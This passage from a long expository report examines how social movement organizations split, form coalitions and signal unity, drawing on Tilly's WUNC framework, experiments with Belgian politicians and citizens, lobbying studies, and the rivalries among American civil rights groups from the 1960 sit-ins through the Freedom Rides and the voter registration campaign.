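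The two organizations developed different tactics that a single organization would have had trouble combining. The National sought a federal amendment and also sought voting rights through the courts. Anthony voted illegally in 1872 to test the law, and in 1875 the Supreme Court ruled, in another suffragist's case, that citizenship did not include the right to vote. The National also took up divorce and working conditions. The American kept to suffrage, concentrated on the states and published the *Woman's Journal*, which respectable supporters could read without endorsing Stanton's views on marriage.

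The movement achieved little in those 21 years. Women gained the vote in a few western territories, but every state referendum on full suffrage failed, and in 1887 the Senate rejected a federal amendment by 34 votes to 16. Opposition to women's voting was evidently a greater problem than the division among suffragists, because progress remained slow after the merger of 1890. Four western states had women voters by 1896, but no other state joined them until 1910.

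The merger also narrowed the movement. The combined organization put most of its effort into the states, and in 1896 it formally rejected Stanton's criticism of the Bible. Matilda Joslyn Gage, a longtime leader of the National, left in 1890 to found a group that opposed the influence of the churches. The movement split again before it won the federal amendment. Alice Paul's faction broke with the national leadership in 1914 and later picketed the White House, while the larger organization lobbied President Wilson. Congress approved the amendment in 1919. Historians still debate how much each side contributed, so it is unclear whether the second split helped, but it did not prevent success.

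Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe a later Texas campaign in which division had a more visible benefit. Moderate feminists gained allies in a legislature that had been closed to them by contrasting their limited proposal with a sweeping equal rights amendment to the state constitution. The legislature eventually passed the sweeping amendment too. Kretschmer adds that the study's researchers would not recommend this strategy as a first choice. They expect healthy coalitions to do better where politicians are already willing to listen.

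### Dividing the name and the list

A departing faction needs supporters, and the quickest way to reach them is through the parent organization's membership list. It may also want the name, which donors and reporters already know. When Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) broke apart at its 1969 convention, two factions each claimed to be the real SDS. One held the national office and the membership records, and closed the office within a year. Supporters had no reliable way to tell who represented the organization.

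The NAACP's dispute with the Legal Defense Fund showed that a name is hard to share. A mailing list is easier to share if members can also belong to other organizations. The Sierra Club could lend its list because members who joined Friends of the Earth did not have to resign from the club. If the list is lent for a single mailing, the people on it decide whether to join, and the parent organization keeps everyone who doesn't reply. An organization that requires exclusive membership would help its rival take its members by lending its list.

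A split causes less resentment if both sides agree before anyone leaves on who will finish the work that a foundation has already paid for, which staff may go, and what each side will tell reporters. It also helps if the new group intends to do something the old one does not, as Friends of the Earth did. Some organizations can avoid a split. Kretschmer observes that large, formal organizations often let local chapters and specialized committees choose their own tactics, which gives a faction much of what it would gain by leaving.

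Leaders have a reason not to write rules for separation in advance, since a faction that knows it can leave with a copy of the list has more leverage in every argument. But once a dispute has begun, each side judges any proposed rule by whom it would favor, so the best time to agree on rules is while the organization is still united and no one can predict who will want to leave.

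## When rivals form coalitions

Organizations that have split, or that were never united, can still act together. In a *coalition*, separate organizations pool resources for a shared goal while each keeps its own leaders, members and budget. In their research review *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) note that scholars have found coalitions in virtually every social movement. The partners still compete for money, media coverage and credit, so each has to decide whether joining is worth what it gives up.

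### The decision to join

Meyer (2003), in *Social Movements and Public Policy*, points out that movement organizations have two audiences. They have the most influence with officials when they agree on goals and tactics, but supporters need a reason to choose one group over another. An organization that joins a coalition may therefore gain influence and lose some of its appeal. It should join if

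added chance of winning × value of winning > cost of joining.

An organization will enjoy a victory whether or not it joins the coalition, so the added chance of winning is only the difference its own membership makes. By joining, it gives up money, staff time, the freedom to choose its own demands and tactics, and the distinct identity that attracts its donors.

Suppose a group would pay up to $1 million for a new law. A coalition has a 30 percent chance of winning the law without the group and a 34 percent chance with it, so joining is worth 0.04 × $1 million, or $40,000. Membership would take $20,000 of staff time and lose the group $25,000 in donations from people who could no longer tell it apart from its partners. The group would also give up its freedom to disagree with those partners in public, which it values at $15,000. These costs total $60,000, so the group stays out.

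Opponents then introduce a bill to repeal an older law that the group values at $2 million. If joining the coalition raises the chance of stopping the bill by the same four percentage points, joining is worth $80,000, which is more than its $60,000 cost, so the group joins. At that cost, any stake above $1.5 million is enough, even if the group likes its partners no better than before. The threat may also lower the cost if alarmed donors give more to every group.

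A larger organization may not need a threat to join. If it could add ten points instead of four, joining the campaign for the new law would be worth $100,000 to it. This is one way to understand Zald and McCarthy's prediction, based partly on the work of the economist Mancur Olson, that a movement's leading organization will contribute more than its proportional share to large joint events.

### Threats, opponents and the prospect of victory

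Zald and McCarthy predict that repression will increase cooperation when it threatens the existence of several organizations at once. In 1964, officials at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to stop campus groups from organizing for off-campus causes. The groups, including all three campus Republican groups and many left-wing ones, formed a United Front, which became the Free Speech Movement. Political trials can also increase cooperation, because groups that normally keep their distance set up joint defense funds and their leaders get to know one another.

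A strong opposing movement should also make alliances easier, since the need for a common defense can outweigh ideological differences. The Southern Conference for Human Welfare, founded in 1938, brought together people from organizations as different as the Baptist Church and the Communist Party. They agreed on a minimum program of economic reform and basic justice for Black Americans and left other questions aside.

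Zald and McCarthy also expect alliances when victory seems close, because money is then easy to raise and leaders worry less about keeping their own organizations alive.

The best-known evidence on these predictions comes from Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986). According to Van Dyke and Amos, she found that abortion rights organizations worked together when they faced threats, such as possible cuts in Medicaid funding for abortions, and when new opportunities arose, such as when states removed restrictions. She suggests this is partly because supporters give more when the movement may soon win or lose something important, so the groups compete less for donations and can spare some staff for joint work.

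Van Dyke and Amos cite Hathaway and Meyer's research on peace groups that lobbied in the 1980s among the studies that link coalitions to threats and plentiful resources. They also cite it as evidence that coalitions can drain their members and increase competition among them. Meyer describes how churches, community associations and service organizations took up the issue of nuclear weapons as public interest grew. When interest faded, groups tended to emphasize different parts of the issue or drop it.

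Van Dyke (2003), in *Crossing movement boundaries*, examined protest by American college students across multiple movements from 1930 to 1990. Threats, including hostile political leaders, brought student groups together. Organizations that worked on many issues, such as Students for a Democratic Society, helped form broad coalitions.

The evidence on scarcity is less consistent. A poor group has more reason to share a partner's resources, but meetings and joint events take money and time it may lack. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful, yet they also describe Argentine women's groups that overcame their differences during an economic crisis. Hard times can make winning more valuable and joining together harder, and either effect may be larger. Scarcity is also predicted to lead to conflict, but this prediction holds best when the groups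 have no urgent joint demand.

### Shared members and brokers

Cooperation should also be more likely between organizations that share board members or ordinary members, according to Zald and McCarthy. They expect someone who sits on the boards of two similar groups to recommend cooperation and keep each group informed about the other, although they suspect that many boards do little. In some Southern communities in the 1960s, CORE and the NAACP had nearly the same local members, so the two could hardly avoid cooperating on tactics. Shared members are a weaker link between national groups that recruit by mail, because in many of these groups fewer than half the members renew each year.

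Later researchers have focused more on *brokers*, or bridge builders, who have ties to several organizations. A broker can explain one group's concerns to another and vouch for its reliability before the two have worked together. Van Dyke and Amos report that Corrigall-Brown and Meyer found that past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organizations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq.

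Without a broker, groups that seem like natural allies can fail to form a coalition. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organizations never joined them. The feminists were busy with other issues, and nobody in their organizations had the connections to make the strikers' case.

Shaffer (2000), in *Coalition work among environmental groups*, surveyed leaders of environmental groups and found that groups were more likely to join coalitions if they had professional leaders with ties to other organizations. The survey cannot show whether the ties came before the coalitions, because coalitions also create ties. The evidence from Win Without War is more convincing on this point because the groups had worked together before the coalition formed.

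### How much agreement a coalition needs

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, was an obvious ally for the woman suffrage movement, but McCammon and Campbell (2002) found that the two did not work together at first because they had conflicting ideas about the roles of men and women. According to Van Dyke and Amos's summary of the study, suffragists later emphasized differences between the sexes more and argued that politics needed women's special knowledge. The WCTU's members found this easier to accept, and the two groups then formed a coalition.

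Anna Howard Shaw led the voting rights department of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) and was later president of the largest national suffrage organization. In an 1888 letter described by the Library of Congress (2023), she recalled that a temperance supporter had asked her whether suffrage was more important than prohibition, and that she had answered "a hundred times more." The partners evidently did not have to agree on which goal mattered more.

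The alliance also brought the suffragists new enemies. The suffrage leaders Carrie Chapman Catt and Abigail Scott Duniway at one point thought the WCTU was harming their cause because it provoked the powerful liquor lobby. According to the Oregon Secretary of State, opponents of woman suffrage stirred up fears that women would vote to ban alcohol. An ally can therefore reduce the chance of winning, even if it brings many members and asks for nothing in return.

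Some coalitions need very little agreement. In the late nineteenth century the WCTU campaigned for pure food alongside the Farmers' Alliance and the National Consumers' League. The farmers blamed big business in the East, the WCTU believed that impure food led to drinking, and the League argued that women had a duty to protect their households. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu concludes that these different reasons broadened the coalition. In many other studies, ideological differences prevented cooperation. Van Dyke and Amos explain the conflicting findings by how closely the partners worked together. Groups can each use their own arguments to support the same bill, but they have to agree on slogans, speakers and tactics if they plan events together.

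In the studies reviewed, the most common conditions for forming a coalition are threats and opportunities, personal ties, and compatible beliefs. How much the members' beliefs must overlap depends on the work they do together, and scarcity can either encourage or discourage coalitions. However, many of these studies start from coalitions that formed, so they cannot show how often the same conditions failed to produce one.

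### Event coalitions and lasting coalitions

Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and unsuccessful attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They studied *event coalitions*, which organizations form for a single protest. Common interests and a shared way of presenting the issue were necessary but not sufficient. Organizations also had to expect to benefit from pooling resources, and had to make credible promises to deliver what they had offered and to settle disputes.

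The credibility of a group's partners can matter as much as the threat they face. Suppose the group in the earlier example thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that its partners will keep their promises, and that its own contribution is useless if they don't. Joining to stop the hostile bill is then worth $56,000 instead of $80,000, less than the $60,000 cost. The group stays out even though it wants the same outcome as its partners and has a lot to lose.

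Preparations for an event can also sort people into separate organizations. In the interview *Mike Dolan, People for Fair Trade/Network Opposed to WTO*, one of the Seattle organizers recalled how a "Street Committee" became the Direct Action Network. Dolan's group opened an office and hired staff, after much worry about how the staff should relate to the steering committee. With separate organizations, neither the office nor the people who wanted to take direct action in the streets had to manage the other's work.

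An event coalition has a fixed end, which limits what its members risk, while a lasting coalition has to keep making decisions, including about issues nobody foresaw when it formed. Sapiro (2020), in *Power and Fragility of Social Movement Coalitions*, observes that partners who agree on every issue may still disagree about which should come first, and that the disagreement becomes crucial when resources are tight.

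Coalitions that form under threat often dissolve once it passes, because the benefit of membership shrinks while the costs remain. After the hostile bill in the example fails, the group has only the campaign for the new law, where membership is worth $40,000 but still costs $60,000. Heaney and Rojas found a case of this in the American antiwar movement. According to Van Dyke and Amos, many Democrats had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem, so they stopped taking part after their own party won the White House, and the coalition broke up. American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the decisive change was in how supporters saw the threat.

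A continuing threat does not guarantee cooperation either. Two antiwar coalitions, United for Peace and Justice and the more radical ANSWER, worked together at various times between 2003 and 2005, then stopped even though public disapproval of the war was still growing. Inside Higher Ed reports that nobody could quite agree on why. The two had a long history of antagonism, and United for Peace and Justice wanted to concentrate on ending the war because the most organizations agreed on that issue.

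Even formal umbrella organizations tend to serve a single campaign. Kleidman (1994) compares such organizations in three American peace campaigns (1936–1937, 1957–1963 and 1979–1986).

Some coalitions do outlast their original purpose, because partners who have learned to trust each other spend less time negotiating and worry less about surprises. If this cut the group's cost of cooperating from $60,000 to $35,000, it would stay in the coalition after the hostile bill failed. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, and its members came to support one another on issues they had previously ignored. But it depended on the unions for staff and communications, and it collapsed when that support declined and old ideological differences resurfaced.

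A new issue can also turn a tolerable difference into an obstacle. Although Feminists for Life opposed abortion, it worked with the National Organization for Women in the early 1970s on the Equal Rights Amendment and on violence against women. After *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, the issue became central to feminism, and the group found it increasingly hard to find feminist partners.

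### Domain agreements

Partners can make cooperation easier by agreeing on who does what. In such a *domain agreement*, each accepts the other's tasks and competence, and they settle what each will provide in return. The agreement may be a written contract or only a habit.

Zald and McCarthy use the Freedom Rides of 1961 to illustrate an agreement between groups with compatible skills. CORE sent riders through the South to challenge segregation on buses, and when the police arrested them, the NAACP strained its resources to provide lawyers. This spared CORE from building a legal department and the NAACP from adopting CORE's tactics. Zald and McCarthy suspect that the SCLC had a similar arrangement with the ACLU and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, since the SCLC's own lawyers mostly protected the organization and its leaders.

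Research on other coalitions suggests that dividing the work helps. Van Dyke and Amos describe a comparison of 14 protest events, which found that coalitions attracted more participants when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on mobilizing people. In another case, community groups sustained an alliance with labor unions partly by letting the unions speak for the workers.

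Groups with similar tactics are more likely to get in each other's way, so they need an agreement more, but they find it harder to reach one. For example, two lobbying groups can divide legislators between them only if each gives up contacts it values. They may do better by dividing territory. Zald and McCarthy note that organizations can agree to divide geographic areas as well as functions.

### The case against merging

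Zald and McCarthy argue that leaders and key members care more about preserving their own organization than about efficiency, so even organizations that cooperate well may resist merging. They attribute the case for merging to an imaginary "managerial technocrat" who overlooks this priority. Many funders share the technocrat's reasoning that one office costs less than two and that officials would know whom to call.

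Separate organizations can reach people whom a merged one would lose. In the first example in this report, two inclusive groups had 300 members each, and 90 people belonged to both. Suppose everyone pays $100 a year to each group they belong to, and the groups merge. If a fifth of the 420 people who had joined only one group dislike the other enough to quit, 426 members remain. Because 84 people have left and the 90 who used to pay twice now pay once, income falls from $60,000 to $42,600. The merger saves money only if it cuts expenses by more than $17,400.

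Variety among groups encourages new tactics because one group can test a tactic while the others continue with what they know. If the tactic fails, that group suffers most of the damage. If the cause had only one organization, its leaders would have to decide whether everyone should take the risk.

Having several organizations also protects a movement from repression. If the authorities have a 30 percent chance of shutting down any given organization, a movement with only one has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. With four organizations and independent risks, the chance of losing all of them is less than 1 percent. Real crackdowns usually hit several groups at once, so the risk is higher than that, especially if the groups share an office, a bank account or a set of leaders. A coalition that pools too much therefore gives up part of this protection, even if its members never formally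 merge.

Rivals sometimes merge, most often in the labor movement, where exclusive bargaining rights give them a reason to combine as well as to fight. The United Farm Workers formed when two organizations with different ethnic memberships merged. The AFL and the CIO merged only after the AFL broadened its policy agenda to resemble the CIO's more closely.

According to Zald and McCarthy, people often propose mergers when a movement is declining and rarely consider them when victory is near. The case for separate organizations is weakest during a decline, because having a variety of groups helps little if none of them can pay its staff. A merger may then be the only way to keep even one of them going.

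## What a show of unity tells officials and the public

The members of a coalition have to decide how much of their disagreement to show outsiders. Officials and voters rarely attend a movement's meetings, so they judge it by what its supporters do in public. In the best-known account of what they look for, *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1993) defined a social movement as a sustained challenge to people in power through repeated public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which researchers abbreviate to WUNC.

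According to Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements as Politics*, marchers can show worthiness by dressing neatly and bringing clergy or mothers with children, and unity by wearing matching badges, marching in ranks or singing together. They can show numbers by filling a street, and commitment by turning out in bad weather or resisting repression. Tilly traced these displays to Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s, when protesters had to answer the charge that they were a few malcontents who spoke for nobody else and endangered public order. A large, orderly crowd with one demand countered that charge and suggested that the issue would affect people's votes.

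According to Tilly, the attention a movement receives depends on the four traits multiplied together:

numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness.

Strength in one trait can therefore make up for some weakness in another, but a movement that scores close to zero on any trait loses its political standing. If a movement scores 0.8 out of 1 on all four traits, the product is 0.41. If a quarrel then reduces its unity to 0.4, the product halves, and even perfect scores on the other three traits would not quite restore it. Tilly meant the formula as a loose description of how people judge a movement, not as a measurement.

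### What counts as unity

At a march, unity means everyone makes the same demand. Among organizations, it usually means they support the same bill or sign the same statement. People also call a movement united when its organizations merely refrain from attacking one another, which they can do without agreeing on a program. A movement can be united in some of these ways and not in others. In July 2009, dairy farmers from French-speaking Belgium blocked traffic in Brussels over low milk prices, while Flemish farmers' organizations, which shared the grievance, preferred to negotiate.

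A diverse crowd can also be united in its demands, as when students, pensioners and trade unionists all want the same law.

Unity is partly a performance. Tilly describes organizers working frantically behind the scenes to build coalitions, invent group names, patch up disagreements and settle which complaints to air on the day. Outsiders see the result, so a united march does not prove the organizers agree about much else.

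### Unity as a signal

A show of unity is useful to an official only if strong movements appear united more often than weak ones do. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a movement is strong, meaning that its supporters will still be voting and campaigning on the issue in a few years. Suppose also that strong movements appear united 80 percent of the time and weak ones 40 percent of the time.

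Out of 100 such movements, 30 are strong, and 24 of those appear united. Of the 70 weak ones, 28 appear united. So 24 of the 52 movements that appear united are strong, and seeing unity raises the official's estimate of a movement's chance of being strong from 30 to about 46 percent. Seeing division lowers the estimate to 12.5 percent, because only 6 of the 48 movements that appear divided are strong.

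If 30 of 100 movements are strong but all 100 stage unity, a show of unity doesn't help an official tell which ones are strong. Organizers still have a reason to stage it, because if only one movement appeared divided, an official would probably assume it was weak.

Wouters and Walgrave (2015), in *(De)mobilizing Description*, examined 544 Belgian television reports on protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2010. Five coders rated how the protesters came across on Tilly's four traits (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment) and on diversity, with combined scores for each ranging from 5 to 25. Unity had the highest average, 18.9, and varied the least. Wouters and Walgrave concluded that journalists take unity for granted and mainly notice when it fails. Journalists reported, for instance, on quarrels over who should walk at the front. In 2008, the organizers of a march by Congolese migrants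 disagreed about the route and briefly split up, and the report on that march had the lowest total score of all.

When nearly all movements look united, an official learns far more from seeing division than from seeing unity. Suppose strong movements appear united 98 percent of the time and weak ones 90 percent, and an official thinks a movement has a 30 percent chance of being strong. Seeing unity raises that estimate only to 32 percent, while seeing division lowers it to 8 percent. The movement then gains almost nothing from another joint statement but can lose a lot from one public quarrel. This assumes that weak movements quarrel more than strong ones. If growing movements quarrel more because they have more organizations and more money to fight over, an official who knows this should not treat a quarrel as a sign of weakness.

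### Experiments with politicians and citizens

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested Tilly's claim on 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of parliament and 12 ministers. Of the politicians they approached, 65 percent took part. In the spring of 2015, each participant watched two fictional television reports, each about a minute long, on a march for a clearer and more humane asylum policy. The two reports were opposites on every trait.

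In the united version of the march, everyone had come for the same reason and with one message. In the divided version, some marchers wanted a clearer asylum policy, others were demonstrating for peace in Syria, and everybody seemed to have their own reason. The large march had more than 5,000 people and the small one about 500. Marchers were calm in the worthy version and broke shop windows in the unworthy one. In the committed version, they had already planned their next protest.

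After each report, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher their answers were after the version with more of each trait. For comparison, the last row shows how much higher the answers of politicians from left-wing parties were than those of other politicians with similar views on asylum.

| | Attention to the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Intention to act |
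|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Left-wing party | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Only unity and numbers had a statistically significant effect on all three scores. Worthiness clearly affected only agreement, and the effects of commitment could be due to chance. The effect of unity was modest, about a third as large as the difference between left-wing and other politicians. A march with all four traits scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none. The statistical model behind these totals adds the effects together, so the experiment does not test Tilly's idea that they multiply.

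Wouters and Walgrave suspect that the effects would be larger on a newer issue, because politicians already had firm opinions about asylum. But watching two opposite reports in a row may have made the differences more obvious than they are in ordinary news. The politicians also said what they would consider doing, which is easier than doing it.

The marchers in the divided version did not disagree with one another, which is the experiment's main limitation for organizations that quarrel. No Belgian politician opposed the goal of peace in Syria, and nobody at the march spoke against it. The result is good evidence that officials respond better to a focused message, but it does not show how they respond to a feud. Older research that Wouters and Walgrave cite is also about focus. William Gamson found that single-issue groups succeeded more often than groups with several issues, and Fassiotto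 and Soule found that women's protests with focused messages were more likely to get Congress's attention.

Ordinary citizens seem to respond to unity too. In *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, Wouters (2019) showed similar videos to people in Belgium and the United States. The Belgian videos were about asylum seekers, and the American ones were about a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. In both countries, people were more supportive when the demonstrators were united, well behaved and diverse. In the American experiment, this was partly because viewers identified more with such demonstrators. As with the politicians, people's existing opinions strongly affected their reactions.

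Diversity helps movements, which suggests that they do best when different kinds of people make the same demand. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* reports three online experiments that support this. Movements that focused on a single issue and had a demographically mixed membership scored higher on Tilly's traits (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment), and people were more willing to join them.

### Agreement among unlike organizations

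Officials learn much of what they know about a movement from its organizations' letters and lobbyists, not from marches. Early studies found that groups using coalitions succeeded no more often than others, or even less often, so lobbying together is not enough to impress officials. Later researchers have asked which coalitions succeed. In a study of how American federal agencies write regulations, Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions had influence when their members showed a consensus and some of them could supply technical information.

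In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2020) examined the positions that organizations took on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die because no committee takes them up. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many industries and causes. Large coalitions did worse than small ones when other things were equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

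In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz illustrates the pattern with two Republican bills. The bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and the organizations that opposed it were much more diverse than those that supported it. The tax cuts passed in the same Congress, even though more organizations opposed them than supported them, and their supporters were more diverse than their opponents.

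Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can pass. Suppose a chair thinks a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing if the committee takes it up. A group endorses 80 percent of the bills that would pass and 40 percent of those that would fail, so its endorsement raises the chair's estimate to 67 percent. A second group's endorsement raises the estimate to 80 percent if that group is equally well informed and decides independently, but adds nothing if it always takes the same position as the first. Ten organizations that share donors, members and opinions may therefore tell the chair little more than one of them would.

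Organizations from different fields also have contacts with different legislators, so their support can help a bill pass as well as predict that it will. But some of the association between broad support and passage may exist because organizations from many fields endorse bills that already look likely to succeed.

Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were more successful than uniform ones on issues that many organizations lobbied on, but less successful on issues that drew less lobbying. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about making a decision without broad support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives unlike partners a reason to overcome the difficulties of working together.

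Officials also respond to some kinds of diversity in a coalition more than others. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules that American federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions with different types of organizations, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. This may be because an agency drafting a rule needs information that no single organization has, and support from both parties does not supply it.

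### The case for visible disagreement

If an endorsement is informative only when an organization might have withheld it, some public disagreement is useful. If the second group in the example endorses every bill its ally proposes, whether or not the bill can pass, the chair learns to ignore its endorsements. The chair pays more attention to support from a group that has opposed some of its ally's bills, because the chair can see that the group makes up its own mind.

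Organizations that always speak together can also say only what all of them accept. Suppose five organizations consider ten proposals, and each has an 80 percent chance of accepting any proposal, independently of the others. They will agree on about three on average. If they are less alike and each has only a 60 percent chance, they will agree on fewer than one. The diverse coalitions whose agreement impresses officials most may therefore have the fewest shared proposals. Separate statements let each organization explain what it really wants, and officials can learn from them which compromises would satisfy which organizations.

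Open disagreement may also make a moderate organization look reasonable, although the experiments on radical allies found at best a small gain in public support. Moderates who want this benefit have to make sure people can tell them apart from the radicals.

But opponents can exploit visible disagreement. Tilly notes that officials who don't want to grant a movement's demands try to discredit its displays, for instance by questioning whether its leaders represent anyone. A quarrel between organizations makes this easier. In December 2002, the *Harare Daily News* called for a stronger movement against Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe, but conceded that it was understandable to think the movement had split. Tilly attributes the splits to the government, which had repressed some of its opponents and co-opted others. Officials may cause the division they treat as a sign of weakness.

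The harm a quarrel does to a movement may depend on what the quarrel is about. In March 2003, Belgian television reported that a man whom other organizations disliked was walking at the head of a march against the coming war in Iraq. Coders in Wouters and Walgrave's earlier study still gave the march 23 out of 25 for unity, apparently because the marchers so clearly opposed the war. However, the coders were judging a news report and did not have to decide anything about the war.

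Researchers know much less about disputes between organizations than about mixed messages at a march. In the closest experiment, the Austrian one on climate groups, a moderate group gained support by distancing itself from radicals' actions. It tested members of the public, who may be more forgiving than a legislator looking for a dependable partner. Leuschner (2024) has since run an experiment with 1,124 local politicians in Sweden, which varied who was protesting and what they demanded but not whether the protesters agreed with one another.

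The experiments with politicians therefore leave out the two situations that rival organizations face most often: supporting different bills on the same problem, and accusing each other of betraying the cause. Competing bills give an official a choice between proposals, while accusations give the official a reason to distrust both organizations. A study that treated the two as a single kind of disunity could miss the effects of each.

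## The American civil rights organizations, 1957 to 1970

Between 1957 and 1970 the American civil rights organizations competed for money, students, press coverage and access to the president. In the same years they won the strongest civil rights laws since the 1870s. The table lists the five best-known national groups.

| Organization | Founded | Main supporters | Main methods | Income around 1960 |
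|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP | 1909 | Members in local branches nationwide | Lawsuits and lobbying | Dues and gifts |
| National Urban League | 1910 | Black and white professionals, business leaders | Job placement, social services | Businesses, foundations, local charity drives |
| CORE | 1942 | Small interracial chapters, mostly in the North | Nonviolent direct action | Small gifts |
| SCLC | 1957 | Black ministers and churches in the South | Mass protests led by Martin Luther King | Collections in Black churches |
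| SNCC | 1960 | Black Southern students | Sit-ins, later rural organizing | Small gifts and grants |

The NAACP was by far the largest of these organizations. Roy Wilkins, a cautious former journalist, led it from 1955. According to *Leading from the back* (Ryan, 2009), a study of Wilkins based on the NAACP's archives, the NAACP's closest competitor was the SCLC, because the two worked in the same communities and sought the same contributions. The NAACP had set up a department in 1947 to recruit through churches, and the SCLC was built on churches. CORE seemed less of a long-term threat, and Wilkins was more forgiving toward it.

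President Kennedy's aides knew about these rivalries and encouraged him to see some leaders more than others. Wilkins met him at least twice in early 1961, while King waited months for a meeting. One aide argued that seeing Wilkins again would strengthen Wilkins's leadership.

### The sit-ins of 1960

On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. No organization had planned the protest. George Simkins, president of the local NAACP branch, asked CORE's national office for help because he had recently read a CORE pamphlet about sit-ins. By mid-April the protests had reached more than 60 cities. That month Ella Baker, the SCLC's executive director, brought student leaders together at a conference that the SCLC had in effect paid for, and urged them to form an independent organization. They founded SNCC, which became a rival to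 the SCLC.

In *From Protest to Organization*, Biggs and Andrews examined whether the sit-ins helped the established groups grow. Membership in the NAACP's Southern branches grew 26 percent in 1960, compared with 10 percent the year before, and membership in its college chapters in the Southeast doubled to 2,161. But college membership fell by almost a quarter between 1961 and 1962. CORE had chapters in 12 of the 334 cities in the study at the end of 1959 and in 22 by June 1962. After allowing for other differences among the cities, Biggs and Andrews found no sign that organizations grew faster where students had held sit-ins.

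One reason is that CORE's field workers were busy traveling from protest to protest to teach nonviolent methods when people in Durham and Atlanta asked about starting chapters that spring. The sit-ins spread a tactic much faster than they built any organization, and the established groups lost little by helping. The NAACP attracted students in 1960 and then failed to keep them.

### The Freedom Rides and the legal bills

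In May 1961 CORE sent 13 riders south from Washington on two buses to test a Supreme Court ruling against segregated bus terminals. A mob in Alabama set one bus on fire, and another mob beat the riders in Birmingham. Zald and McCarthy treat the legal help that followed as a clear domain agreement, in which CORE supplied the riders and the NAACP supplied the lawyers.

The letters that Ryan quotes suggest a looser arrangement. James Farmer, CORE's director, planned the rides without the NAACP, though he expected to need its lawyers and money. NAACP leaders in Greensboro and several other places welcomed the riders, but a branch officer in Richmond refused to cooperate and called the rides a "publicity stunt." In Mississippi, Medgar Evers of the NAACP proposed dividing the territory, with CORE concentrating on cities where the NAACP was not already working, but CORE did not accept.

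Mississippi set high bail, and CORE soon faced more than $300,000 in legal costs. Wilkins offered $1,000, which Farmer thought was the most Wilkins could give without asking his board. Thurgood Marshall, who ran the separate NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told Farmer to use the Fund's bail money, roughly $300,000. Marshall's offer increased the friction between the Fund and the NAACP.

CORE and the NAACP also disagreed about how to use lawyers. Farmer wanted riders to refuse bail and fill the jails until segregation became too expensive to maintain. The NAACP told its young members to plead not guilty and accept bail, because it wanted convictions to appeal. As Wilkins told a meeting in Jackson, a law is still on the books after someone has spent 90 days in jail for breaking it. Protest and litigation were less complementary than Zald and McCarthy's account suggests, because they required different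 things of the person arrested.

CORE received most of the attention during the Freedom Rides. NAACP students in Jackson had already held a sit-in at the public library, which led to arrests, a boycott of classes and a march to the city jail, but the national press focused on the riders. For a time, reporters looking for a comment on civil rights called CORE first. The historian John Dittmer argues that the rides ended the NAACP's dominance in Mississippi.

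Wilkins made his resentment public in June 1963, when he complained that other organizations got the publicity while the NAACP supplied the people and paid the bills. The complaint was partly fair. Protests by other groups created a lot of work for the NAACP's lawyers, and many NAACP members took part in demonstrations that the press credited to other organizations. But the largest sum for the Freedom Rides came from the Legal Defense Fund, and the NAACP had no comparable campaign for reporters to cover.

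The rivalry over the rides helped the movement. Wilkins, who had privately called the trip a "joy ride," told the NAACP's student members to test bus segregation on their way home from college. In November a federal order banned segregation in interstate bus travel. The NAACP lost some standing in the rivalry, particularly among the young.

Shared members did not always make cooperation easier. In late 1961, the president of the Richmond branch reported that CORE and the NAACP often had the same members there, who raised money for each group separately, so both groups were asking the same neighbors for money.

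### Voter registration and Albany

The Kennedy administration wanted the movement to turn from confrontation to voter registration. According to *Philanthropy and Social Movements* (Abrahamson, 2016), officials took the idea to Stephen Currier, a young philanthropist whose wife had inherited part of the Mellon banking fortune. In July 1961 Currier's Taconic Foundation hosted a meeting of more than five hours, where the civil rights leaders agreed to a joint campaign. Taconic promised $250,000 over two years, and other small foundations added more. The Southern Regional Council, an interracial research group, distributed the money to the five organizations and to local projects.

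None of the organizations wanted to lose control of its own program. Wilkins insisted that nobody use the money for protests or recruitment, and that the NAACP keep its existing registration drives. SNCC's members argued so fiercely over whether to take part that the organization created separate wings for protest and registration. When SNCC and CORE chose isolated rural areas of Mississippi as their territory, Wilkins was furious because he thought the same effort would register far more people in Southern cities.

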